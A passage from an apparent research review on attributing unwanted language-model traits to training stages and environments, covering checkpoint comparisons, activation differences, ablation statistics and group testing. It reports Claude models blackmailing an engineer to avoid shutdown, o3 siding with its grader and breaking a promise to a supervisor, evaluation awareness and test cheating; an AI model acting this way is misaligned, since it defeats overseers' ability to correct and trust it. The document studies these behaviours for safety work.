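Most published comparisons are coarser and use one checkpoint from the end of each training stage. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares four Olmo 3 checkpoints this way, using 100 questions that came with hints. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to follow the hints. After DPO, the model concealed their influence more often, and reinforcement learning made no significant difference. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) finds that in Tülu 3, another family of open models, quirks from the supervised data sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in later stages, but generally did not disappear. The researchers could not predict whether a given quirk would grow or shrink.

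Comparisons between checkpoints are hard to interpret because each training stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), Olmo 2's recall failures on 400 test items fell from 194 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. The later stages may be less effective at improving recall, or fine-tuning may have left them little to improve. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem by training models in five ways, with supervised fine-tuning alone, followed by DPO or GRPO, or followed by both in either order. The researchers usually balanced the data before the final stage so that most models entered it with no strong preference either way.

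In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a more direct test on production models. Its interpretability team applied Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared these models with the released ones. The tests covered choices in alignment dilemmas, evaluation awareness, refusals of harmless and harmful requests, and cheating when asked to speed up an algorithm. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized user prompts and used automated raters to look for unwanted behavior.

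The two kinds of model scored very similarly across the tests. The team was surprised to conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It cautioned that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

This comparison approximates the leave-one-out effect of everything after supervised fine-tuning. The similar scores show that the earlier stages are enough to produce these traits. Reinforcement learning could still have an effect, because two later stages could push a trait in opposite directions and cancel out. It could also have acted earlier, through the model that wrote the fine-tuning examples, since Engels and Nanda found that such a model can pass on its traits. If reinforcement learning gave that model a habit, the new model would learn it from the examples, and the habit would appear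 not to come from reinforcement learning.

The results from user prompts are weaker evidence than the others because the team believes many of the raters' positives are false. If a rater wrongly flags 3% of all responses, true rates of 0.5% and 1% appear as about 3.5% and 4%, so a twofold difference looks small.

### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Some changes do not show up in a model's ordinary answers. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards, so it behaves just like a model that follows the developer's intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) separates the two by altering models' beliefs about the grader and observing how their behavior changes.

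They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is a gap:

rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the leadership prefers it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used log-odds for the main comparison because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

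They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run, without safety training, that was part of training OpenAI's o3. For each checkpoint they trained 36 models, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairings of authorities and both directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, the leadership, users and a fictional EU law. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gap for pairings without the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Those pairings serve as a control for the possibility that later checkpoints simply absorb invented documents better, which should affect all the pairings. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

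A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

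The result fits earlier work on the same run. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reported that o3's remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in alignment evaluations, although the run included no alignment environments. In a test that had the model fill in a survey about its wish for power, it reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Reasoning about oversight and reward changed again in later training stages. It fell from 54.9% of samples late in the run to 2.7% in the deployed model in a test about falsifying logs, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test that gave the model a reason to underperform. An investigator who examined only the deployed model would have misjudged the effect of reinforcement learning in both tests.

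*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) compared checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and reported that the reward-seeking effect did not replicate on Olmo 3. The work was a project for ARENA, an AI safety training course.

The two results are compatible if reward-seeking depends on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning. The amount does seem to matter for evaluation awareness, which roughly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1. The only difference between these models is that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 had also gone through DPO before reinforcement learning, whereas the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training.

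The measurement may also have failed. The method works only if the model absorbs the documents and recalls them during the test, and Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some of their environments. Results also differ widely between model families. Before any training to cheat, the average gap in the grader's favor on one coding style was 33 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 2 points for Kimi K2.5. Training them to cheat raised the gaps to 86 and 15 points, so the method does respond to a known cause, but a small gap is hard to interpret without such a check on the same model. The o3 trend also comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much it would vary by chance.

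### Where Claude's blackmail came from

In fictional scenarios, the finished Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic had no clear idea which stage of training had produced this behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. The model might have generalized badly from other training, such as training in the environments that teach capabilities. Or safety training might have failed to cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

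The researchers concluded that the blackmail was largely due to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was chat without tools, while the blackmail scenarios had the model acting through tools. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had shaped the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI. Training on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misbehavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Adding unused tools to the safety environments also made misbehavior fall faster during reinforcement learning.

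These findings support the conclusion but do not prove it, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. For example, stories about good AIs could suppress a habit that reinforcement learning had taught. The most relevant evidence about the original cause is a checkpoint comparison by Kutasov and colleagues, who prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model with different training on Anthropic's principles and tested each throughout reinforcement learning. Alignment kept improving in all four, including the baseline, and they took this as evidence against both explanations that blame post-training.

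There is good evidence that safety rewards did not favor blackmail. The evidence against bad generalization from capabilities training is much weaker, because the runs used only environments that target harmlessness, which are the most likely to reduce misbehavior. Tracking the trait through training on the capability environments would test that explanation more directly.

### Why the studies point to different stages

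The findings trace unwanted behavior to pretraining for Claude, to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning for Gemini, and to reinforcement learning for o3. They disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Anthropic counted harmful actions, as did several of DeepMind's tests. In o3's survey test, harmful actions were as frequent at the end as at the start, but reasoning about oversight increased. Reinforcement learning can change the conditions under which a behavior appears without changing its overall rate, and DeepMind's experiment did not measure whether behavior depended on the model's beliefs about the grader.

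Findings on evaluation awareness conflict. DeepMind found little difference between its models, but evaluation awareness rose during reinforcement learning in both o3 and Olmo 3. The source of the fine-tuning data may explain this. A model fine-tuned on rollouts from a heavily trained reasoning model can learn the behavior before its own reinforcement learning begins, as Olmo 3 apparently did from DeepSeek-R1, while a model fine-tuned on data with little such reasoning has to develop it later. If this is right, the same behavior can begin at different stages in different laboratories' pipelines, and a result from one is a poor guide to another.

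### Comparing activations between two checkpoints

A behavioral test can find only the traits it looks for. Comparing activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, can give a clue to what changed between two checkpoints without a prior guess. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the training. At each of the first five token positions, they computed

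average difference = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

They interpreted this difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a specially designed prompt to see which words the model associated with it. Second, they added it to the model's activations while the model wrote, which pushed the output toward the subject of the training data. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary" and the second produced recipes.

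The test covered 33 models with known, narrow training, including false facts, harmful advice and a secret word. An AI agent that received these results and could question the models five times identified the broad subject of training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. Knowing the subject can help trace a behavior because it may match an environment, but a match does not show that the environment caused the behavior.

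The traces are strong because every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject. The model can improve on all of them by shifting its activations in one constant direction, and the shift then also appears on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations along that direction with those from before training, which made the model worse on its training data. When they mixed unrelated text into the training, the traces faded quickly. With equal amounts of narrow data and unrelated text, no agent's average grade was high enough to count as identifying the subject.

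Broad training dilutes the traces in the same way. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace in these experiments, and a run that mixes hundreds of environments probably resembles chat training more than training on a narrow topic such as baking. The traces are more likely to survive when developers save checkpoints just before and after a phase of training on one kind of environment. This is an extrapolation, since the 33 models learned by imitation, not from rewards.

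Investigators can also track finer changes with a crosscoder, a tool that describes two models with one shared set of internal features and identifies those that belong mainly to one model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) applies crosscoders to successive checkpoints of small Qwen models. Many of the features most specific to supervised fine-tuning appeared early and persisted, so comparing checkpoints soon after fine-tuning starts may reveal much of what the fine-tuning will add.

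## Retraining without a suspect environment

Developers can use reward records and checkpoint comparisons to identify a suspect environment, but to find out whether the trait depended on it, they have to train the model again without it. Most of the work in designing this experiment goes into the controls.

### The protocol

Suppose environment E supplied 5% of a run's rollouts and developers suspect it of teaching the model a trait. They would train three groups of models, or arms, with the same number of updates and the same number of rollouts per update.

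| Arm | Training data |
|---|---|
| Full | All environments in their original shares |
| Without E | E removed, its 5% divided among the others in proportion to their shares |
| Without a random environment | Another environment of about 5% removed, its share divided in the same way |

Each arm contains several runs with different random seeds. The estimate is

effect specific to E = average trait rate without a random environment − average trait rate without E

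Removing a random environment for comparison matters because dropping any environment gives the others more training and makes the mix less varied, and either change may affect the trait. If the trait's rate falls by the same amount whichever environment is removed, the developers have learned nothing about E. It is best to remove a different random environment in each comparison run, since any single one may itself affect the trait.

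Under GRPO, a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward contributes nothing, so two environments with equal numbers of rollouts can provide very different amounts of training. Matching environments by the number of groups whose rewards vary is fairer. Developers also need to fix each environment's sampling share in advance. If the shares depend on the rewards, as they did in the run by Zarov and colleagues, removing E changes the sampling schedule of every other environment.

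The original model, which already exists, is a poor substitute for the full arm because developers usually investigate a model when its rate is unusually high. Nautiyal's planted trait, for example, ended at rates of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 in runs that differed only in seed. A developer who noticed only the model at 1.0 and retrained it without a suspect environment would expect a rate of about 0.7 even if that environment had no effect, and could easily credit the drop of 0.3 to its removal.

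A trait can also become rarer because the model has become less capable. Google DeepMind suspects this is why a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model almost never resorted to blackmail in its tests, since the model rarely noticed that blackmail was an option. Each retrained model therefore needs a general capability test as well as a test for the trait.

Developers who suspect a particular flaw in an environment can repair it and keep the tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model can pass by cheating, for example by exiting before the tests run. As a control, the researchers trained models on a version of the environment with every loophole patched. Repairing an environment changes training less than removing it does, and if the trait disappears, the developers also know that the repair works.

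Papers on reinforcement learning sometimes use "leave-one-out" for a different experiment. *LatentGym* (2026) trained models on three of four environments and tested them on the fourth, to see whether skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Attribution experiments keep the test the same and change only the training.

### How many runs it takes

Nautiyal's three rates have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. To detect a drop of size Δ between two arms whose runs have standard deviation σ, the usual formula for the number of runs per arm is

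n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no real effect. z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a drop of 0.3, σ and Δ are equal and cancel, so n = 2 × 2.8² ≈ 15.7. That rounds up to 16 runs per arm, or 48 for all three arms.

Developers without a single suspect have to test many environments. Testing each of the 147 environments that Zarov and colleagues used at the 5% level would produce about seven false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises z₁ to 2.81 for 10 environments and 3.58 for 147. With a standard deviation of 0.3, each arm then needs the following number of runs.

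| Drop to detect | One environment | 10 environments | 147 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 16 | 27 | 40 |
| 0.15 | 63 | 107 | 157 |

Checking all 147 environments for a drop of 0.3 would take 40 training runs without each environment and 40 with all of them, or 5,920 runs, not counting any random removals. No developer could pay for that many runs of a large model.

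The standard deviation is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs. Under the usual assumptions, the true value could be as low as 0.16 or as high as 0.5, the maximum for a rate, so a single suspect could require anywhere from about 5 to 44 runs per arm. Testing each model on more prompts would not help much. With the 20 prompts Nautiyal used, measurement error accounts for only about a tenth of the variance, and the rest comes from training.

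Researchers often use only three runs per condition, as Soubki and colleagues did. With this much variation, three runs can reliably detect only a drop of about 0.7, which would require the trait to vanish. A permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences from shuffling the runs between conditions, cannot reach the 5% level. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%.

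Some traits vary much less between training seeds than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Scores varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than any change to the data or training recipe had moved them. The share of responses that never gave the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, yet all three models reasoned in Greek every time. The researchers advise measuring the variation between seeds before running ablations. That measurement took them one extra training run.

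Developers can sometimes use fewer runs by pairing them. The two runs in each pair start from the same checkpoint with the same seed, one with E and one without, and the analysis uses the difference between them. The drops that Nautiyal measured after removing the planted cause were 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30. Their standard deviation is 0.10, whereas the standard deviation for differences between independent runs would be about 0.42. However, at least one of those pairs started from a rate of 1.0, and rates at their ceiling vary less than usual.

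Two runs that share a seed can still diverge. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), models learned from 1,200 examples written by a model that preferred destructive actions. The researchers removed one more destructive example that their filter had missed and trained again. With one seed, the rate of destructive actions rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing a bad example is unlikely to have made the model worse, and the researchers attributed the jump to seed-level variance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that runs can diverge even with every seed fixed, because some parallel computations do not give exactly the same result twice. Reinforcement learning adds another source of divergence, since a small difference between two models changes the rollouts each one trains on next.

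### An ablation from capabilities research

Researchers who want to improve models, rather than explain bad ones, use much the same design. In *POSEIDON*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 97,659 environments from scientific code, with four types of task: reproducing a whole analysis, carrying out part of one, filling in a missing function, and correcting an error. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on successful attempts by a stronger model. They then removed each task type in turn, controlling for the total amount of data and the mix of source repositories.

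| Training data | Average score on four benchmarks | Change from all four types |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 55.3 | −8.5 |
| All four task types | 63.8 | |
| Without reproduction | 58.3 | −5.5 |
| Without partial analyses | 57.6 | −6.2 |
| Without completion | 59.1 | −4.7 |
| Without correction | 58.8 | −5.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each type contributes something the others do not. But the four drops add up to 21.4 points, while the whole dataset improved the model by only 8.5. If the types made separate contributions, the drops could not sum to more than the gain. The types may depend on one another, or the model that all four drops are measured against may have come from a lucky run, which would make every removal look harmful. The paper gives only one score per variant, so there is no way to tell whether that happened.

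The datasets may also differ in size. The scores for training on all four types are identical to those of the model trained on the full set of 64,477 successful attempts. A dataset without one type could match that size only by repeating examples or adding new ones. If the reduced datasets were smaller, part of every drop reflects the smaller amount of data. Training a model after removing a random quarter of the data would have shown how large that part was.

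### Full reruns, restarts and smaller models

A full rerun repeats reinforcement learning from the beginning. It captures all of the environment's effects during that stage, including any that occurred long before the trait became visible. But the original run is hard to reproduce faithfully. Zarov and colleagues were still fixing their environments while the model trained, so an exact repeat would require restoring every version at the right point in training.

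Even a full rerun of reinforcement learning keeps what the model learned in earlier training stages. In Khalifa's experiments, only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on data in which 1.2% of the examples cheated, two of the models that had not learned to cheat reached cheating rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning. A rerun that starts after the fine-tuning would not reveal where the cheating came from, and it would keep anything E had contributed through fine-tuning examples.

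Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the trait's onset takes less computation than a full rerun. In the example run from the checkpoint comparison, which lasted 3,000 updates, the trait stayed at 1% until update 1,000, then reached 12% at update 1,500 and 25% at update 2,000. Restarting at update 500 with and without E and stopping at 2,000 would take half as much computation as full reruns. Stopping at 1,500 would take a third as much, but the largest drop developers could observe would be 11 points instead of 24. With the same variation between runs, they would need nearly five times as many runs as when stopping at 2,000, and about three times as much computation overall. Lower rates usually vary less, which would reduce this difference.

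For a fair comparison, the runs that keep E also have to restart from the checkpoint, because it may not include the optimizer's running averages or the state of the task sampler. Without them, even a run with nothing removed can depart from the original. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity diminishes rapidly as training proceeds. Pairs of runs that restart from a later checkpoint may therefore stay closer together.

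The main weakness of restarting from a checkpoint is that E has already helped train it. If E raised the trait's rate from 0.01% to 0.5% before update 500, ordinary tests would have missed the change, and other environments might then raise the trait to a visible level without E. The experiment would understate E's role. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on one kind of reasoning task affects performance on another, and that these effects depend on the order of training, so E may also have made the model more likely to learn the trait from a different environment. Restarting from progressively earlier checkpoints helps check for this. If removing E has a larger effect from earlier checkpoints, E was contributing to the trait before its visible onset.

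A short rerun can also make a removed environment seem to matter less than it does. *SCOPE* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four kinds of writing and analysis task, and trained four variants that each left out one kind. The model trained on all four kinds beat the best variant by 0.24 points after the first round of training, 0.99 after the second and 1.55 after the third.

Developers could instead run the experiment on a smaller model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on 10 mixes of pretraining data and compared their losses (a measure of prediction error) on six test sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally tracked those of 760-million-parameter models, even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The small models used 175 times less computation. Models that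 used 370 times less computation tracked the 760-million-parameter models poorly on two of the six tests.

Those results concern average prediction error after pretraining. There is less reason to trust small models for unwanted habits learned through reinforcement learning, because a model cannot be rewarded for an exploit it never finds. After the same contaminated fine-tuning, Khalifa's two most susceptible models cheated in most rollouts, two smaller ones stayed below 20%, and Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, although it is about as large as the two most susceptible. Raising the share of cheating examples can make a small model cheat more. When the researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and replaced clean examples with cheating ones until these made up 5%, 10% or 20%, Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two smaller models, ended up cheating about 80% of the time. Developers could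 likewise raise a suspect environment's share, but they would then be testing a stronger influence than the one in the original run. If a small model shows the trait when trained with E but not without it, that is a good reason to test the large model, but E remains a suspect even if the small model never shows the trait.

### Why filtering Gemini's data did not work

Filtering out suspect examples and retraining is a removal experiment on a finer scale. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in the June 2026 work by Engels and Nanda, found that this often failed to remove unwanted traits from Gemini's supervised fine-tuning. The team considered seven explanations:

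1. The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalizes from them.
2. Examples written by a closely related model pass on its traits even when their content is unrelated. Researchers call this subliminal learning.
3. Some examples identify the assistant as Gemini, and the model adopts traits that pretraining text associated with Gemini.
4. The remaining examples still fit the kind of assistant that has the trait, so the model becomes that assistant.
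5. The prompts do not cover situations like those in the test, and the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
6. Certain prompts push the model toward the trait however good the answers are.
7. Pretraining fixes the trait so firmly that any fine-tuning data would bring it out.

The team studied three traits: expressions of negative emotion after repeated criticism, doubts that the year is really 2026, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. It trained several copies of a pretrained-only Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, using answers from a different source for each copy. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. When Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote the answers, the trained model's scores broadly followed those of the model that wrote them.

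The answers therefore explain most of these two traits, which counts against explanations based on prompts or pretraining alone. Subliminal learning is also unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same initial parameters. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and barely depended on the source of the answers, so it probably comes from something specific to Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts.

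To find which answers were responsible, the team mixed the two sources. For each feature it tested, it grouped the prompts where either source's answer had that feature. It used Gemini's answers for that group and Olmo's for the rest, then tried the reverse. In other runs, it dropped the group.

| Feature of the answer | Prompts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Suggests that the situation may be a simulation | 2,327 |
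| Mentions a date | 734 |
| Plays a role | 540 |
| Refuses the request | 210 |
| Refuses, in the WildGuardMix safety dataset only | 89 |

Training on Gemini's answers to the 734 date prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest produced date confusion. Using Olmo's answers for the date prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it, while dropping the date prompts had almost no effect. The 540 role-playing prompts gave the same pattern for blackmail, and the team thinks Gemini's blackmail comes from a readiness to play roles. Blackmail was also easier to induce than date confusion. Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase it.

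Dropping the date prompts leaves the model with no direct examples of how to treat dates, and the rest of Gemini's answers seem to be enough to bring the confusion back. Swapping the answers adds 734 examples of the proper behavior, which might suppress date confusion wherever it came from, so a successful swap alone does not show that the original answers caused it. The reverse mix shows that the original answers can teach the trait, but they were not essential to it, since dropping them did not remove it.

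All of these mixtures used Olmo's prompts. The team has proposed, but not run, similar experiments that use Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts and replace some or all of the answers. These experiments would be closer to the question developers face, and they are the natural next step for studying negative emotion, which seems to depend on Gemini's prompts.

The nearest equivalent to a swap in reinforcement learning is a patched environment whose grader rewards the proper behavior, since no other model writes the answers. By analogy with the Gemini results, patching a flawed environment may work where deleting it fails, but nobody has run that comparison for these traits.

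### What a null result means

When the trait is just as common without E, how strongly this counts against E as a cause depends on the number of runs. With 16 runs per arm, a standard deviation of 0.3 and no observed difference, the 95% interval for the drop extends to about 0.2 in either direction. This rules out a larger effect, but if the trait's rate is 0.7, E could still account for more than a quarter of it. With three runs per arm, the interval extends to about 0.7, so E could account for nearly all of it.

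A null result with a narrow interval means that deleting E would not fix the model, which is useful for planning a repair. E may still have helped teach the trait, since several environments may reward the same behavior and any one of them may be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in preference data. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed to encourage sycophancy most strongly, then retraining, did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples chosen by the same ranking method cut a different unwanted behavior by 63%. The paper's conclusion is that the cause of sycophancy is spread across the data, although the method may have ranked the wrong examples highest.

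Another possibility is that the trait predates reinforcement learning, as Google DeepMind's comparison suggests for Gemini. If so, removing a single environment would probably change little. Testing the model from just before reinforcement learning takes much less compute than a set of reruns, so it should come first.

When removal has no effect, developers can add E to a mix of environments that does not produce the trait. If the trait then appears, E can teach it, even though the original model would have learned it without E.

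## Group tests across many environments

Removing 147 environments one at a time, with enough repeats to detect a drop of 0.3 in the trait's rate, would take 5,920 training runs. Group testing needs far fewer because each test covers many environments. It works best when only a few environments could have caused the result.

### From blood samples to environments

During the Second World War, the United States screened men called up for military service for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood from several men and analyzing the mixture. A negative result would clear everyone in the pool, and after a positive result the laboratory would test each man separately. If a share p of the men are infected and each pool contains n men, the expected number of tests per man is

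1/n + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is each man's share of the pooled test. The rest is the chance that his pool contains an infection, in which case he needs a test of his own. If 1% of the men are infected, pools of 11 are best and reduce the number of tests by 80%. If 30% are infected, even the best pool size reduces it by only 1%.

Each test consists of training a model on a subset of the environments, and the result is positive if the trait appears. Nobody appears to have published a search like this over a language model's environments or other training data, so the procedure described here is adapted from theory.

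Dorfman wrote that group testing saves money only when infections are rare and testing a group is cheaper than testing its members separately. Training meets the cost condition, because a run of fixed length costs about the same with 64 environments as with one. Whether it meets the rarity condition depends on the trait. A verbal tic may come from a single grader, but 60 of the 147 environments that Zarov and colleagues used leaked some form of the answer. If each of those 60 could teach a model to look for leaks, almost every group would test positive. The share of environments teaching the trait would be 41%, and *Group Testing*, a survey by Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), cites a proof that no procedure guaranteed to find every defective item beats testing each one separately once 36.9% of the items are defective.

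### Searching by halves

Suppose exactly one of 128 environments teaches the trait, it does so regardless of which others are included, and every run gives the correct result. Developers first train on 64 of them. If the trait appears, the responsible environment is among those 64, and otherwise it is among the rest. The next run uses half of the 64 remaining candidates, and so on. Because 2⁷ = 128, seven runs identify the responsible environment.

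Developers can also do the seven runs at the same time. They number the environments from 0 to 127 in binary, with seven digits each, and include an environment in run i if its i-th digit is 1. The results then give the binary number of the environment that taught the trait. For example, if environment 37 (0100101) taught it, the trait appears only in runs 2, 5 and 7.

When several environments may have taught the trait, developers can find one by halving, remove it, and train on the rest. If the trait is still there, they search again. With two such environments among 200, each search takes at most eight runs, plus one to check whether the trait remains, for a total of at most 18.

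This number of runs is close to the minimum. A method that always finds the pair needs a different pattern of results for each of the 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs. Fourteen yes-or-no results have only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, so the method needs at least 15 runs. With 14, the chance of identifying a randomly chosen pair is at most 82%. Removing each environment separately takes 200 runs.

| Culprits among 200 environments | Possible sets of culprits | Minimum number of runs | Repeated halving, at most |
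|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 19,900 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 | 2.5 billion | 32 | 45 |
| 10 | 22 quadrillion | 55 | 90 |

Repeated halving becomes less efficient as the number of culprits grows, because the first few groups in each search are large and almost always test positive. Aldridge and colleagues describe a remedy, based on an algorithm by Hwang, that divides the environments into as many groups as there are culprits and then searches each group. For 10 culprits among 200 environments, this takes at most 70 runs.

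Halving is also slow, because each run must wait for the previous one. If a run takes two weeks, 18 runs take 36 weeks. Aldridge and colleagues report that when the problem is large and a small chance of error is allowed, two batches of parallel tests can come close to the minimum number of tests. The first batch uses random groups to produce a shortlist. The second tests each item on the shortlist separately and uses more random groups to look for culprits the first batch missed.

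### Training on a group or removing it

Training on a group of environments shows whether the group is enough to produce the trait, while removing the group shows whether the trait needs it. The two tests are easy to confuse, partly because a run on 100 of 200 environments is also a run with the other 100 removed. If the trait appears in that run, the 100 environments used are enough to produce it and the other 100 are not needed, though those others may also be able to teach it.

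The difference matters when two environments, A and B, are each enough to produce the trait.

| Training run | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|
| All 200 environments | Yes |
| All except A | Yes |
| All except B | Yes |
| All except A and B | No |
| 100 environments, including A but not B | Yes |
| 100 environments, including neither | No |

Removing any one of the 200 environments leaves the trait in place, so developers who tried only single removals would conclude that no environment was responsible. Removing a random half eliminates the trait only if that half contains both A and B, which happens about a quarter of the time. The halving search finds A and B one after the other, because a group tests positive if it contains either. Developers have to keep searching after they find the first, since repairing only that one would leave the trait in place.

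Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, found this kind of redundancy in a poisoned set of images. They trained classifiers on random subsets and measured how strongly each model favored the wrong label that the poison promoted. Removing up to half of the images at random made no difference to the poison's effect. The effect changed only when the subsets contained between about 10% and 50% of the full set.

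If the trait appears only when A and B are both present, the results reverse. Removing either one eliminates the trait, and a half that contains only one of them tests negative, so a halving search can wrongly rule out that half. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes delta debugging, a search procedure from software engineering that can handle this case. Given a set of program changes that together cause a failure, the procedure tests each half. If neither half fails, it divides the changes into smaller parts, then tests each part alone and the set without that part. It stops when removing any one of the remaining changes would eliminate the failure.

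Delta debugging takes about log₂ n tests for n changes at best and n² + 3n at worst, or 16,768 runs for 128 environments. If either of two environments is enough to teach the behavior, delta debugging stops after finding one, so developers would have to remove that environment and search again to find the other. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) argues that an error usually comes from several mislabeled training examples, and that it is unclear how delta debugging would search all their combinations.

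Testing related environments together can make the search much shorter. Cleve and Zeller searched 8,721 changes for the one that had broken a debugger. They needed 470 tests when they split the changes without regard to location and 97 when they grouped them by function. Much of the reduction came from avoiding combinations that did not produce a working program. Developers could group environments by supplier or shared grader, so that environments with the same flaw fall into the same group.

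Training on a small group also increases each environment's share of the rollouts. In a run of fixed length, an environment that supplied 1/128 of the original rollouts supplies 1/64 in the first round of halving and all of them in the last. An environment that favors the trait only slightly might teach it at the larger share, even though it had little effect in the original run. Developers can prevent this by keeping each suspected environment at its original share and filling the rest of the run with environments they have already ruled out. This would also help when a model trained on only a few environments learns too little to show the trait.

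### When a run gives the wrong answer

Developers have to choose a cutoff to turn a trait's rate into a yes or no. The trait Nautiyal planted had a mean rate of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. For a trait that variable, a cutoff of 0.3 would miss about 9% of the runs that included its cause if rates were normally distributed. A lower cutoff would miss fewer, but would wrongly flag more runs in which the trait had some background rate.

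If each result independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a seven-round halving search has only a 0.9⁷ = 48% chance of success, because every result must be right. A mistake in the first round removes the responsible environment from the search and wastes the remaining six runs. Training on the last remaining environment alone will usually reveal that a mistake happened, but not in which round. A mistake in the last round wastes only a run or two, so early rounds are the most worth repeating.

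Three runs per round with a majority vote raise the chance of success to 82% but take 21 runs in total. Training separately on both halves in each round is more efficient. With one culprit, exactly one of the two models should show the trait. If both or neither do, at least one result is wrong, and developers repeat the pair. The search picks the wrong half only when both results are wrong. This method succeeds about 92% of the time and takes 17 runs on average. If both models keep showing the trait, each half may contain a culprit.

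Error-correcting codes make the parallel design more reliable. With seven-digit numbers, one wrong result is enough to point to a different environment. With 15 digits, developers can choose 128 numbers that each differ from all the others in at least five places. They then do 15 runs and pick the environment whose number matches the results in the most digits, which gives the right answer if at most two results are wrong.

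| Design for one culprit among 128, with 10% errors | Training runs | Consecutive rounds | Chance of finding the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
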